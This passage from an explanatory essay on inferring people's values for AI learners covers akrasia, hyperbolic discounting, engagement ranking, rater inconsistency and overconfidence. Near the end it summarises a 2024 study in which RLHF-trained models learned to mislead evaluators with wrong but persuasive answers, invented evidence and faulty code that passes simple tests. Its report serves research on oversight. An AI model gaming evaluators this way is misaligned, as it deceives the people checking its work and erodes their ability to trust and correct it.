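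Most later philosophers have thought that Davidson's account leaves out real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says that his reasons for abstaining are so strong that it would be best to abstain, but that he is drinking all the same. He seems to have judged outright that abstaining is best while still drinking, which Davidson's principles make impossible. Alfred Mele rejects the tight link between judging and wanting. He holds that a desire can be stronger than the person's evaluation of its object would warrant, for example because the reward is close.

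Mele's view is more useful for a learner. In the noisy-rational model, the value of an option determines how often people choose it, apart from random error. If nearness makes an option more tempting without making it more valuable, the error is systematic, and a learner can try to model it.

### Broken resolutions, changes of mind and false beliefs

Richard Holton thinks philosophers are wrong to equate weakness of will with acting against one's better judgement. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) compares two people who are convinced that they should give up meat but still eat it. One has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in each time to a steak. The other cheerfully admits to being inconsistent and has never intended to stop. Both act against their better judgement, but Holton would call only the first weak-willed.

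The first has broken a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention meant to hold firm against desires that the person expects to feel later. For him, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, but drinks after one, is not weak-willed in this sense, because the plan was silly and sticking to it would have been mere stubbornness. Holton originally offered this as an account of what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. Stroud and Svirsky (2019) mention in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that he later became less sure of that.

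Whatever the right use of the phrase, the two accounts direct a learner to different evidence. Davidson's depends on what the person judges at the moment of acting, which nobody else can observe. Holton's depends on an earlier resolution, and a machine may have a record of that. Suppose the owner tells the robot on Monday not to bring crisps after dinner, and on Friday after dinner asks for crisps. The request could have any of these explanations:

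- Change of mind: the owner has thought again and now judges that an occasional packet does no harm.
- False belief: the owner thinks the packet contains the carrot sticks that Monday's rule allows.
- Acting against one's values: the owner still thinks the rule is right and asks anyway.
- Rationalisation: the owner wants the crisps and, because of that, has found an argument that tonight does not count.

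Telling the owner what is in the packet would expose the false belief, but an owner who acts against his or her values already knows what is in it. Davidson gives a similar case of false belief, in which a man thinks it would be wrong to send a valentine to Marjorie Morningstar, and sends one to Marjorie Eveningstar without knowing that they are the same woman. He has not acted against his judgement, since he did not know he was doing what he thought wrong.

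A change of mind is hard to distinguish from rationalisation. Holton says that people who revise a resolution after concluding that its premise was false are not weak-willed, even if the conclusion was unreasonable, unless it was produced by the desire they had resolved to resist. People who rationalise are therefore weak-willed on Holton's account, but they are not acting against their present judgement, because the desire has changed it. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that it is usually more rational to give in with a clear head than to rationalise. People who give in with a clear head are also more informative. Their choice may be misleading, but they can still say accurately whether they think the rule is right, whereas rationalisation distorts both the choice and the answer.

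### Hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists and economists model the extra weight people give to near rewards with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. One version divides the reward's value by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days.

Someone who discounts in this way will take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55 today. But offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person will choose the $110, because the two feel like $3.23 (100/31) and $3.44 (110/32) today. On day 30, the person switches and takes the $100. With these numbers, the two options feel equally good nine days before the $100 is due, and after that the smaller sum looks better.

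Caring less about the future does not by itself make a person's preferences reverse as rewards get closer. For someone who discounts at a constant rate, each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, whether that day is tomorrow or a month away. If they prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, they will also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31.

A more general formula divides the reward by 1 + kd, where k is how steeply the person discounts. Any k above 0.1 produces the switch between $100 and $110. The formula describes how strongly rewards attract a person at different delays, not which reward the person judges best. It fits Holton's account of resolutions well, since people make a resolution while both rewards are far off and the larger one looks better, so that they will keep to it when the smaller one is close.

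### Inferring values from someone who gives in

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into reward inference. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats lapses as random noise may predict this person's smoking very well but still misjudge what the person values.

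Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. A person at position s chooses each action a with a probability that depends on its expected utility, EU:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

The noise parameter α plays the same role as β in the noisy-rational model. U(s, a) is the action's immediate utility, and d is how far in the future the person imagines taking it. The last term averages over the next position s′ and the next action a′, so the person adds up discounted utility along the whole imagined route. If k is 0, the person doesn't discount and plans as in the ordinary noisy-rational model.

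To plan a route, people also have to predict their own later actions, and Evans and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. A naive person assumes that their later self will value rewards as their present self does, and so predicts the next action from C(s′, d + 1). A sophisticated person knows that each reward will seem more valuable when it is close, and so predicts the next action from C(s′, 0). When the time comes, both choose with d = 0, so only the sophisticated person's prediction is correct.

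The main example has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice, who is naive, sets out on the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes a Donut Store and she goes in. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route to the cafe.

As an invented example, suppose donuts are worth 6 and a meal at the cafe is worth 14, with k = 1 and no noise. The nearer donut shop is 5 steps from the start, and the other is 6 steps away on the short route to the cafe. The short route takes 10 steps and the long route takes 12.

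| Option | Value from the start | Value one step from the donut shop on the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts at the nearer shop | 6/6 = 1.00 | – |
| Donuts at the shop on the short route | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 14/11 = 1.27 | 14/6 = 2.33 |
| Cafe by the long route | 14/13 = 1.08 | – |

Alice sees that going to the cafe by the short route has the highest value, so she sets off that way. One step from the donut shop, she values the donuts more than the cafe. Beth knows that the short route will end in donuts, so she values that route at only 0.86, which makes the long route her best option.

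The learner considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), and uses Bayes' rule to find which ones make the observed steps probable. Alice's route makes little sense for a consistent person, whatever she prefers. A consistent person who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer shop, and one who wanted the cafe would have kept walking. So either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than donuts, but not too much more. With the numbers above, and donuts still at 6, that means between 11 and 18. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it she would have resisted the donuts and gone on to the cafe.

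Beth may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and believed the Noodle Shop on her route was open, then settled for the cafe when she found it closed. A learner that does not know what Beth believed has to consider both this explanation and a plan to avoid temptation, which imply different favourite meals. If she strongly believed the shop was open, her route suggests a strong liking for noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence about noodles.

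Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three outings by one person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's long route. A learner that doesn't model hyperbolic discounting concludes that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Their learner, which does model it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. The long detour is hard to explain unless the person was avoiding something, while the two donut visits fit someone who prefers the cafe but sometimes gives in to temptation. The probability rises if the learner starts by assuming that very noisy behaviour is unlikely. Still, a learner that acted on the 0.59 estimate would, by that same estimate, be wrong about 41% of the time.

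### What human judges infer

In one experiment, the researchers also asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, after telling them that she knew the area and had gone to the cafe twice before. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, ahead of a wish for variety, a liking for long walks or a plain preference for donuts.

Without that background, people thought of temptation less often. In a second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. They mostly mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop, or preferences, such as liking one branch better than the other. The learner ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the calculation for Alice, so other things being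 equal, the learner considers it less likely than explanations that work for many values.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings with two donut visits, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the learner's 0.59. But their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. The result does count against the rule that people prefer what they choose most often, since that rule predicts a clear majority for donuts.

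These tests measure whether the learner's inferences match people's, not whether either set is correct, because the agents on the grid had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues list more realistic settings and better standards than human judgement as next steps.

### Crisps, salad and social media

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

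In their model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform and gets value from what the user sees there. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. If v is the average value of an item and W is the value of spending the time elsewhere, an average visit has

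value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length in items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the time while system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when it would like to leave and system 1 keeps scrolling. If the value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are as follows:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
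|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform tries increasingly moreish content, visits grow longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest visits always leaves the user with zero value. This happens even though the platform in their model is trying to make users happy and treats longer visits as a sign that it has succeeded.

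It also cannot find its mistake by looking at visit lengths alone. A visit of 14 items is worth 6 to the user if p is 0.8, but 14 if p is 0 and the content is good enough to hold system 2's interest for that long. Making the content more moreish can also help the user, up to a point, if tempting posts are more enjoyable too. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behavioural models with even small amounts of other data. They count only system 2's preferences as the user's own, a choice that their mathematics does not justify.

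Recent studies have compared what people click on with what they say about it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to other groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

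*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young American adults said they wanted from a news feed with how they used a mock one. Of the 38 people who got as far as this comparison, 34 showed a gap. The researchers interviewed 21 of those 34 and excluded one interview for quality problems. The remaining 20 people said they wanted high-quality news but had often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable, and they blamed the way platforms rank posts. The sample was small and recruited online, so the share with a gap is weak evidence about young adults in general.

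Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw less toxic content, but enjoyed the platform just as much, when their feed reduced the influence of extreme users. This feed moved very frequent posters down and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Researchers compared it with a feed ranked by engagement and one in order of time. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed users every week. If people chose engaging posts because they enjoyed them more, a feed with fewer of them should have been less enjoyable.

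### Is the choice the real preference?

Economists have traditionally treated what people choose as what they prefer. On that view, the owner who eats the crisps prefers to eat them, and any deeper preference is speculation about something nobody can observe. The philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion about values. He argued that judgements about what one ought to do are meant to guide action, so a person who could act on such a judgement but doesn't cannot sincerely hold it. He explained apparent counterexamples as people who were unable to resist, like Medea, or who said "I ought" and meant only that others would say so.

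The economist's view keeps the learner from inventing noble motives for people or dismissing tastes that others look down on. But people's choices sometimes conflict. The person who takes $100 today picks $110 when both sums are a month away. Beth's detour is also a choice, and it makes sense only if she wants to keep her later self away from the donuts. An economist can reply that a person has different preferences at different times and that neither is a mistake. That is consistent, but it provides no way to decide which preference a machine should serve, so the machine's builder has to use some other standard.

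Hare's point about lip service is a serious problem for anyone who relies on stated values, because people can easily claim a value they don't hold in order to sound sensible. Suppose that half of all owners would rather eat fewer crisps, and that 90% of these say so. If 60% of the others say the same because it sounds respectable, the statement raises the probability that an owner wants to eat fewer only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that 20% of the owners who want to eat fewer, and 1% of the others, buy a cupboard with a time lock. An owner who has bought one is about 95% likely to want to eat fewer. A learner should give more weight to a stated value when the person has given something up to act on it.

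Kim and colleagues asked people to design a feed for a fictional person, to reduce the temptation to look good. The participants preferred accuracy and diversity for this person too, and judged the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. This makes it less likely that they were only flattering themselves. But it is easy to recommend for somebody else what you would not choose yourself, and these participants had just shown that they clicked on other things.

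### Huckleberry Finn

People sometimes act better than their stated principles. In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to hand Jim over because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When he has the chance, he can't do it, and he considers this a failure. His stated principle left out his affection for Jim and much else that mattered.

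In Nomy Arpaly's example, Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but each time she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to go on. One day she quits on impulse. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally, because quitting fits many of her beliefs and desires and conflicts with only one judgement. Defenders of the traditional view answer that someone who ignores her own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well.

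A learner needs to know what Huck and Emily care about, and in both cases the action is a better guide to that than the considered judgement. It doesn't have to settle whether they are irrational. A learner that always sided with the considered judgement would help Huck return Jim to slavery. So would a learner that followed Kleinberg and colleagues' rule of counting only the reflective side, if it treated Huck's affection as an impulse. Arpaly's reasoning suggests a better test, which is whether the principle or the action fits more closely with the rest of what the person does and feels. For the smoker who wants to quit, the principle often will. Checking which option is more pleasant or more dutiful is not enough, because for the man who got up to brush his teeth, the dutiful act was the lapse.

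### When there is no settled value to betray

People can act against their values only if they have values that bear on the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that ratings always express preferences, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people have relevant concerns but no ready-made ranking, so they form a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. Some of the workers in Wu's experiment who defended an answer they had rejected may have been doing this.

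Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. Each example consists of two or more scores out of 100 that one rater gave to the same chatbot exchange.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demanded an answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot, which depends on what stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
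| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a fault in the procedure | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the procedure or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

They propose telling the kinds apart by asking again in different ways. A rater can see the same item on another day, the same question in other words, the same two answers in reverse order, or several items that involve the same value. Large swings on an identical item suggest a non-attitude, particularly if the item gives no grounds for a preference. Answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and answers that change with the order suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts. These checks miss raters who understand the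 question differently from one another. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass every check.

The researchers tried parts of this on two existing collections of ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that over half of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about, say, a greeting.

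In the other collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to judge prompts less harmful, which is why leaving them out raised the ratings and flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The increase may be an artifact of the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a group selected for consistency will include more people with high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

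Consistency also can't show that a choice expresses the person's values. The owner who gives in to crisps every evening would pass a repeat test, as would the daily smoker who wants to quit. Repetition can show that the choices have a stable cause, but not whether that cause is a temptation or a preference. Inconsistent ratings, meanwhile, aren't necessarily lapses. The answer about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater who gave it 87 and then 54 may have noticed one quality on one day and the other on the next. A learner that treated either score as a lapse from the rater's true opinion would be assuming an opinion that the rater may never have formed.

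## Overestimated ability

An owner who sends the robot away and tries to lift a sack that is too heavy overestimates how much she can lift. She wants the sack moved, knows where it should go and says what she means. Her error is different from that of the owner who eats the crisps, who knows that it would be better to leave them.

Overestimating one's ability is a false belief, like the belief that the petrol bottle holds gin. It has its own section because people's beliefs about themselves also affect how well they check their instructions and judgements. If someone mistakes a poisonous mushroom for a chanterelle and asks a robot to fry it, telling them what the mushroom is corrects that one mistake. But if they overrate their skill at identifying mushrooms, they will make more such mistakes, rarely look mushrooms up, and perhaps overrule a robot that objects. Similarly, a rater who expects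 to spot any fault at a glance may approve a program without running it.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that psychologists have used one word for three errors:

- Overestimation: thinking that one does better than one does. A student believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three.
- Overplacement: wrongly thinking that one is better than others. She believes she came top, but half the class beat her.
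- Overprecision: being too sure. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

These errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
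|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

The last row shows how far ahead of the other person the students thought they were, minus how far ahead they really were. On hard quizzes, they overestimated their own scores but underrated themselves relative to others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed.

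Moore and Healy can explain this without assuming that people are vain. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. As an invented example, a student expects everyone to score 5, and everyone then scores 1. She might give her expectation a quarter of the weight when she estimates her own score, and half the weight for someone else's:

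- Her own score: ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2
- The other person's score: ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3

She overestimates her own score by 1 and thinks she lost by 1. If everyone had scored 9, the same weights would give estimates of 8 for her own score and 7 for the others', so she would underestimate herself and think she had won.

The theory does not explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. The students gave ranges that they considered about 90% likely to contain a score, but only 73% of the ranges did. Practice did not help them estimate their own scores, even though they learned their results after every quiz.

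An owner who overestimates her ability may take on a job she should leave to the robot. If she overplaces herself, wrongly believing she is better at the job than the robot, she may overrule it. If she is too sure of her judgment, she may not check the result. A learner cannot infer one of these errors from another. For example, an owner may admit that the robot would cook a difficult dish better and still overrate her own chances of cooking it well.

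### Plans and explanations

*Backward planning* defines the planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979, as the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. They picture the steps of their plan instead of recalling how earlier tasks went, and they explain past delays in ways that make those delays seem irrelevant.

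If an owner says she will clear the kitchen by six, a robot should treat this as good evidence of when she wants to finish, but weaker evidence of when she will. A record of the last few times would be a better guide to when she will finish, and a housemate's guess might be too. But the robot should not add time to every estimate, because Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated how long short tasks would take.

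People also overrate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this in 2002. People rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. This overestimation, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

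One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be about either. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also think they already know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

Suppose a dishwasher is leaking and its owner tells a robot to replace the pump. She may be wrong about the cause, even if she has used the machine every day for years. Asking her to explain how a faulty pump would cause the leak might lower her confidence, as writing explanations did for participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments.

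### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who perform badly overestimate themselves the most. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, explains that people who know little about a subject lack the knowledge they would need to notice their error. He says researchers have found the effect in groups including medical residents, gun owners and tournament chess players. Experts underrate their relative standing because they overestimate how much their peers know.

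Critics reply that the pattern can arise even if unskilled people have no special difficulty in judging themselves. If everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 and learns nothing about their performance from taking the test, people who score 2 will have overestimated themselves by 3 and people who score 8 will have underestimated themselves by 3, although they all have equally little insight. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, and Moore and Healy's theory predicts a milder version. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept that poor performers commonly overestimate themselves more than good performers do, but dispute what this implies about the cause.

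A better test is whether poor performers' estimates are also more scattered around the general trend. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with test results, and found the estimates about equally scattered at every level. Hiller's *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this result probably came from the way they had recoded the answers. Gignac and Zajenkowski's reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, reanalysed the data with the conversion Hiller recommended and again found no evidence for the effect. These studies only tested intelligence, and people may judge themselves differently on a narrower skill such as chess.

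The dispute affects how a learner should use raters' estimates of their own skill. If Dunning is right, unskilled raters' self-estimates are the least informative, so the learner needs an independent test of skill. If the critics are right, the learner can interpret everyone's self-estimates by the same rule.

### Inferring a value from a gamble

An owner can make an omelette, which always succeeds and is worth 4 to her, or try a soufflé, which is worth 10 if it rises and nothing if it collapses. She thinks the soufflé has a 60% chance of rising, but the true chance is 30%. She therefore expects it to be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and she chooses it. Its true average value is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the omelette would have been better.

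A learner that has watched her cook may correctly estimate her chance of success at 30% and assume that she uses the same estimate. Her choice then makes sense only if 0.3 × V is more than 4, where V is the value of a successful soufflé. The learner infers that V is more than 13.3, which rules out the true value.

More observations do not correct this. If the owner follows the noisy-rational model with β = 1, she chooses the soufflé 88% of the time, because she expects it to be worth 2 more than the omelette. After enough choices, only 0.3 × V = 6 fits the data, so the learner infers a value of 20. This is twice the true value because the owner believes her chance of success is twice what it is.

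The mistake matters once the robot does the cooking. Suppose its own soufflés rise 35% of the time. Each attempt is then worth 3.5 to the owner on average, less than an omelette. If the robot estimates that a successful soufflé is worth 20, it will value each attempt at 7, make soufflés instead of omelettes, and serve her a collapsed one about two evenings in three.

A learner that knew the owner's belief would conclude only that a successful soufflé is worth more than 4/0.6, or about 6.7, which is less precise than 13.3 but true. The learner cannot infer her belief from her choices alone, because they depend on her estimated chance of success multiplied by the value of a soufflé. A cook who judges her ability correctly and values a soufflé at 20 would make the same choices as this owner.

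### The illusion of control

People often overestimate their control over chance events. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model this by raising the true probability P of each outcome to a power n, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

believed probability = Pⁿ / (sum of Pⁿ over all outcomes).

When n = 1, the person's beliefs are accurate. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.3. When n = 3, cubing these probabilities gives 0.343 and 0.027, which become about 0.93 and 0.07 after rescaling so that they sum to 1. As n grows, the person approaches certainty that the most likely outcome will happen.

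This formula does not fit the soufflé cook, because it exaggerates the probability of the most likely outcome, even if that outcome is failure. With n = 3, she would estimate her 30% chance of success as 7% and make the omelette. The formula fits a driver who thinks a manoeuvre that usually works will always work.

Chan and colleagues' model of optimism fits the cook better. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value), where ω measures the person's optimism, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With ω = 0.125, the cook would judge a 30% chance of a successful soufflé to be 60% if success were worth 10, but only 44% if it were worth 5. A learner that uses this model therefore can't assume that a 30% chance she judges to be 60% for one dish will also seem like 60% to her for another. Still, it should not treat the bias as noise, because in the researchers' simulations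 doing so could be worse than ignoring people's behaviour altogether.

### Options that the person did not have

The learner can also overestimate what a person can do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but spills at least three-quarters of the coffee at every attempt. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

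An invented calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. The robot gives equal probability to two goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it. Each quarter of a cup spilled counts −1 under the first goal and +1 under the second, and β = 1. The person spills three-quarters of the cup.

| Amounts the robot thinks the person could have spilled | Probability that the person wants to keep the coffee in |
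|---|---|
| None, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all | 12% |
| Three-quarters or all (the truth) | 73% |
| Only three-quarters | 50% |

In the last row, the robot learns nothing because it assumes the person had no choice. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if people always choose their best available option, learning nothing is the worst outcome for a robot that assumes too few options. A robot that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong goal. They therefore recommend that robots err on the side of assuming too few.

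The researchers' robot compares each demonstration with versions that are clumsier or need simpler joystick commands. Ten students tested it on three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly with the joystick. It inferred the students' goals more accurately than a robot that assumed they could demonstrate anything, but the researchers had chosen tasks that suited its method.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest nearly the opposite, that a robot should assume a person considered a large set of options. They base this on simulations in which a robot learned from demonstrated routes across a grid. They also give an example in which assuming too many options misleads the robot. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a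 cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In these simulations, the robot did worst when the person could not take the best route and the robot's list left out some of the routes the person could take. The robot then lost an average of 2.06 points from its mistaken list, mostly because of a few very large losses. When its list included all the person's routes, the average loss was 0.23 points. With a partial list, the person's route could be worse than every alternative the robot considered, in which case the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

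Both papers try to prevent a robot from comparing a poor demonstration only with better ones. Freedman and colleagues add bad alternatives to the comparison, while Jonnavittula and Losey remove good ones that the person could not manage. When the person is limited by skill, removing good options seems better. In the simulations, extra options did no harm on average when the person could take the best route, but an unskilled person can't. Freedman and colleagues also chose most of their sets of options at random rather than basing them on real human limitations.

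People who overrate themselves choose among the things they think they can do. If someone moving a cup of coffee with a joystick expected to keep it level, then they chose to keep it level, even if the coffee later spilled. A learner should infer their goal from what they were trying to do, and their skill from how much coffee reached the table.

### Overrating one's own judgement

Raters can also be less reliable than they think. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

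| Task and training | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the answers, but people approved them more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. These evaluators could see the whole passage, unlike the raters who saw only a log of the CUDA installation.

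The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled people far less.

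Approval therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was right. If half of the answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones both before and after training, then by the figures in the first row, an approved answer is right 66% of the time before training and 55% afterwards.

The evaluators did not become cautious enough. On the questions, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after training. On the programs, most of the additional mistaken approvals came with 75% confidence. These figures are hard to interpret because the payments could reward evaluators for overstating their confidence. A verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. Someone who was only 50% sure would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming 100% confidence, but $3 by claiming 75%.

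The study used two models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each, so its results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how often models mislead people. Workers in Wu's 2026 experiment seldom objected to the swapped answers, which is more recent evidence that people check their own judgements poorly.

People can also misjudge how well they work with a machine's help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer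 with AI.

Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings, so the programmers' forecasts may partly reflect a common false belief about AI. Their later estimates are more surprising because they had already reported how long each task took. Those times showed a slowdown, but the programmers still believed they had worked faster. To judge whether its help saves time, a learner should therefore rely more on records of individual tasks than on a person's general impression.

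The slowdown itself is out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both margins of error included zero. METR considers these data unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The true savings were therefore probably larger.

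Self-reports from 2026 are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who were more likely to know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value. Nobody measured the respondents' output, so the survey cannot show how accurate their estimates were. But METR looked into the seven people with the highest estimates. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

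### Failed attempts and confident ratings

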